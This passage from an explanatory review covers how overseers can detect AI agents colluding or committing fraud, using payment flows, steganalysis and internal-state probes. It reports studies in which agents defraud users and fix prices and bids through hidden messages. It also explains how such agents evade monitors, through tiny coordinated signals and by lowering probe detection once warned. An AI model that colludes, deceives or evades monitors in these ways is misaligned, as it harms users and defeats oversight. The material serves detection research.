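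| Model behind the malicious agents | Ordinary agents defrauded | Private chats that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 17% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 0% |

More capable models generally defrauded more users, and almost none refused to take part. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and one fairly weak model, Qwen-2.5-32B, played all the victims, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well today's models would defraud people.

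Ren and colleagues used the flow of resources from victims to fraudsters to measure the fraudsters' success, but not to detect the group. Their countermeasures were adding warnings to posts and chats, using language models to identify malicious agents to block, and encouraging users to share information. Warnings in private chats did not reliably help, and fraudsters based on DeepSeek-V3 became more successful.

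A flow test might have linked the fraudsters better. With DeepSeek-R1, 41 victims paid at most ten agents. If those ten had then sent the money to one account, they would have been the kind of middle accounts FlowScope is designed to detect. If they had kept it instead, each would have looked like a small seller with about four customers, and an overseer would have needed delivery records to see that the customers got nothing. The benchmark doesn't test either case.

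### Agreements that take a few bits

Price-fixers can coordinate by sharing a number, without the payment that a fraudster must eventually receive. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Choosing which of eight bidders should win takes three bits, and choosing a price floor to the cent between $1.50 and $2.77 takes seven. An email proposing such a floor might use 50 tokens. A balance of computing power could not detect 50 extra tokens when an agent's usage varies by thousands from task to task, as in the earlier example. Two agents that already follow the same convention may not need to send anything.

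Language models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for an overseer who can't look inside other companies' models. In one planned test, suppliers' agents bid for contracts and some secretly agree who should win. The detector combines evidence including wording, timing, the use of software tools, and whether what agents write is statistically related to who wins. It does not use payments, which in this test would go only from the buyer to the winner.

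The design has no measured results yet. The numbers in the paper's tables are placeholders that show what results might look like, so they are not evidence that the detector works. The useful part is a mathematical limit on any detector that has the same observations:

**detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)**

Here ε measures how much the colluders' visible behaviour differs statistically from honest behaviour. If ε is 0.005 and the overseer accepts false alarms in 1% of honest cases, no test can detect more than 6% of colluding cases.

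The limit is higher for an overseer who keeps long records. If each round of behaviour is independent, the values of ε add up to 0.5 over 100 rounds, which raises the limit to 51%. A detector that discards its records after each session loses this advantage. Payment records could add information that the messages lack, but only if the colluders pay one another.

### Monitoring the models' internal states

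An overseer who runs the models can examine the numbers they compute internally. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Transcript* for agents that exchange such numbers directly, so nothing appears in the written transcript. The researchers simulated auctions in which the highest bidder wins and instructed some bidders to work together to keep their bids low.

The monitor applies three tests in order. It first checks whether a private message is unusual compared with honest ones. It then checks whether the message makes the receiver bid lower than in an otherwise identical auction where the monitor has blocked or replaced the message. Finally, it looks for internal features that rarely appear in honest messages.

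Kaur and colleagues report the result as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if two colluding cases score 9 and 5, and three honest cases score 7, 3 and 2, the colluding case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is then 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

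The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when all the agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. Even an AUROC of 0.993 can come with too many false alarms to be useful. If one colluder scores higher than 990 of 1,000 honest agents, the AUROC is 0.99, but an overseer who catches the colluder must also flag the ten honest agents that scored higher.

The conditions also favoured the monitor. The main scores combine hidden collusion with collusion in plain text, so they don't separately measure how well the monitor detects hidden messages. The colluders used one fixed code, and the researchers told the receiver to infer a strategy from it. The monitor also needs a matching auction without the suspect message, and an overseer can produce one only by rerunning the agents' decisions.

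In tests with 100 bidders, 20 of them in the cartel, the monitor checked only 20 messages, or 0.2% of the number of possible sender-receiver pairs. It could check so few because the experiment specified which cartel members would communicate, whereas a real overseer would have to find those pairs first.

Kaur and colleagues describe no transfers between bidders. The cartel cut the auctioneer's revenue by 11 to 12 credits for three of the four models and by only 0.6 for the fourth. A balance test would show no gap, because the auctioneer received the lower price and recorded it correctly. Only a comparison with what competing bidders would have paid would reveal the loss.

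### How collusion monitors can seem better than they are

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows how easily such tests can go wrong. It studies *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. Groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of the 2,500 committee discussions, some members had private instructions to steer the group towards the worse option without being noticed, and they succeeded 412 times. In another 1,476 discussions, the agents reviewed flawed code, and the colluders tried to get it approved. This is close to the earlier case of a checker that quietly approves everything.

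Researchers have often scored such discussions after the vote, when the result reveals the colluders. A rule that flags any vote for the worse option had an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion, but it can't detect anything before the vote. For language models that judged the conversations, the AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

In earlier tests, every colluder had received instructions to collude and no honest agent had, so detectors could have been picking up the instructions rather than the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instructions and refused. A published type of probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Their own best probe seemed to separate the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61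 when they removed the instructions from the text the model was processing.

Comparisons with monitors that read messages can also be unfair, because the messages may contain no evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. The best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their best probe caught 86%, mostly by detecting the secret instructions.

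One probe, trained on agents that were free to collude or refuse, did detect the decision itself. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts. If one group in 100 were colluding, about 31% of its alarms would be correct. When the researchers trained the collusive goal into some agents instead of instructing them to collude, their best probe distinguished these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the original threshold, it raised false alarms for 21% to 28% of honest groups.

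Kaur and colleagues avoid part of the problem by including bidders that have the cartel's goal but can't receive its messages. They don't include bidders that receive the cartel's instructions but refuse to follow them, so it is unclear how their monitor would treat them.

No money changes hands in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, so tracing payments would reveal nothing. One of their tests resembles tracing compute. A simple classifier used only message length, number of messages, speaking order and group size, and a usage meter could record the first two. The classifier separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but its AUROC for separating colluders from agents that refused to collude was 0.542, little better than chance. Usage data might therefore show that some agents had received unusual instructions, but probably not whether they had followed them.

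Probes also require access to every agent's internal states, which an overseer won't have when the agents belong to different companies. They may miss other kinds of collusion too. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on discussions from another study in which agents had begun to collude openly without being told to. The probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.89.

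### Human anti-collusion measures for AI agents

Detection is only one of the ways governments fight cartels. Idowu and colleagues sort these methods into five groups and suggest an equivalent of each for AI agents.

| Human measure | Possible equivalent for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, bans and prison | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion from the marketplace | An owner can relaunch a banned agent under a new identity |
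| Leniency for the first to confess | Immunity for the first agent to report, or bounties for agents that expose others | False reports, and agents that don't know they are colluding |
| Monitoring and audits | Logs of messages, actions and memory, with random checks | Agents with similar training may act alike without any agreement |
| Market design | Sealed bids, delayed price information, a mix of models, new entrants | Limits on communication also hinder honest cooperation |
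| Governance | Overseers independent of developers, staged release, a shutdown procedure | Too many interactions for people to review |

Some countermeasures have worked in simulations. Idowu and colleagues describe pricing programs that learned to collude until the researchers penalised any program that charged more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. Language-model agents also colluded less when there were more of them and they used different models.

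Leniency has a strong record with human cartels. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. A proposed equivalent for pricing programs would guarantee the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate with their own cuts. In theory the guarantee never has to pay out, because every seller wants to be first and the cartel collapses. The vending-machine agents betrayed one another without such a reward, but they did so to win customers and did not necessarily report anyone.

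Bringing in new agents may be less effective than it sounds. In the *Sticky Collusion* duopoly, replacing a colluding seller with a new one ended the collusion, but only because the newcomer started with a price above the monopoly level, so customers were no better off. In the double auction, wiping sellers' memories didn't change prices, because the sellers looked up the last price in the public trading record and matched it. This supports delaying or withholding price information, although honest buyers use that information too.

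Punishing the right party is also difficult. The two silent sellers raised their prices without any agreement an investigator could produce as evidence. Their owners may not have wanted or known about the increase, and an overseer would have trouble showing which part of the agents' training or instructions caused it.

### Combining payments, outcomes and messages

The experiments left evidence in different places:

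| Experiment | Payments | Outcomes | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two silent sellers | Nothing between the sellers | High prices | None |
| Vending machines | Sales of stock, but no reported side payments | Shared price floors, soon broken | Emails that proposed the floors |
| Collective fraud | Victims' payments to fraudsters | Victims who received nothing | Posts, comments and private chats |
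| Auctions with a private channel | Nothing between bidders | Low winning bids | Signals only in internal states |
| Committees | None | Votes for the worse option | No public argument for it in 57% of attempts |

No column is enough on its own. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* similarly concludes that no single firm's records can show whether trading agents are colluding, and that reading an agent's written reasoning isn't enough either. In one study it covers, the agent whose written reasoning was most faithful to its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

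Idowu and colleagues recommend responding in stages, with closer scrutiny after a weak warning sign and penalties only after strong evidence. A marketplace overseer could start with prices and bids, which are easy to check. If several sellers' prices looked too high, the overseer could read their messages and trace payments among them. Reading messages only after a warning sign would also protect the privacy of most principals.

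An overseer can also intervene, for example by replaying a market without the sellers' messages, which Idowu and colleagues also suggest. If sellers charge, say, $2.15 with messages and $1.80 without them, the messages are probably helping to keep the price up, even if nobody can decode them. If the price stays at $2.15 without messages, the agents may be coordinating through prices alone, or the price may have an innocent cause such as high costs.

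Combining methods also makes evasion harder. When Mohsin and Rahman told colluders that a monitor was examining their internal states and that they should try to avoid detection, the monitor's detection rate fell from 87% to 55%. An agent that learns to evade one monitor may still leave evidence in another record. But a second method helps only if its errors are fairly independent of the first's.

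Payment records would be most useful for identifying who controls the agents. If funding and withdrawals suggest that two silent sellers are Sybil accounts, the marketplace can treat them as one seller. If the sellers have separate owners and no money passes between them, the overseer still has to explain the high prices, and changing what the sellers can see may work better than looking for someone to punish.
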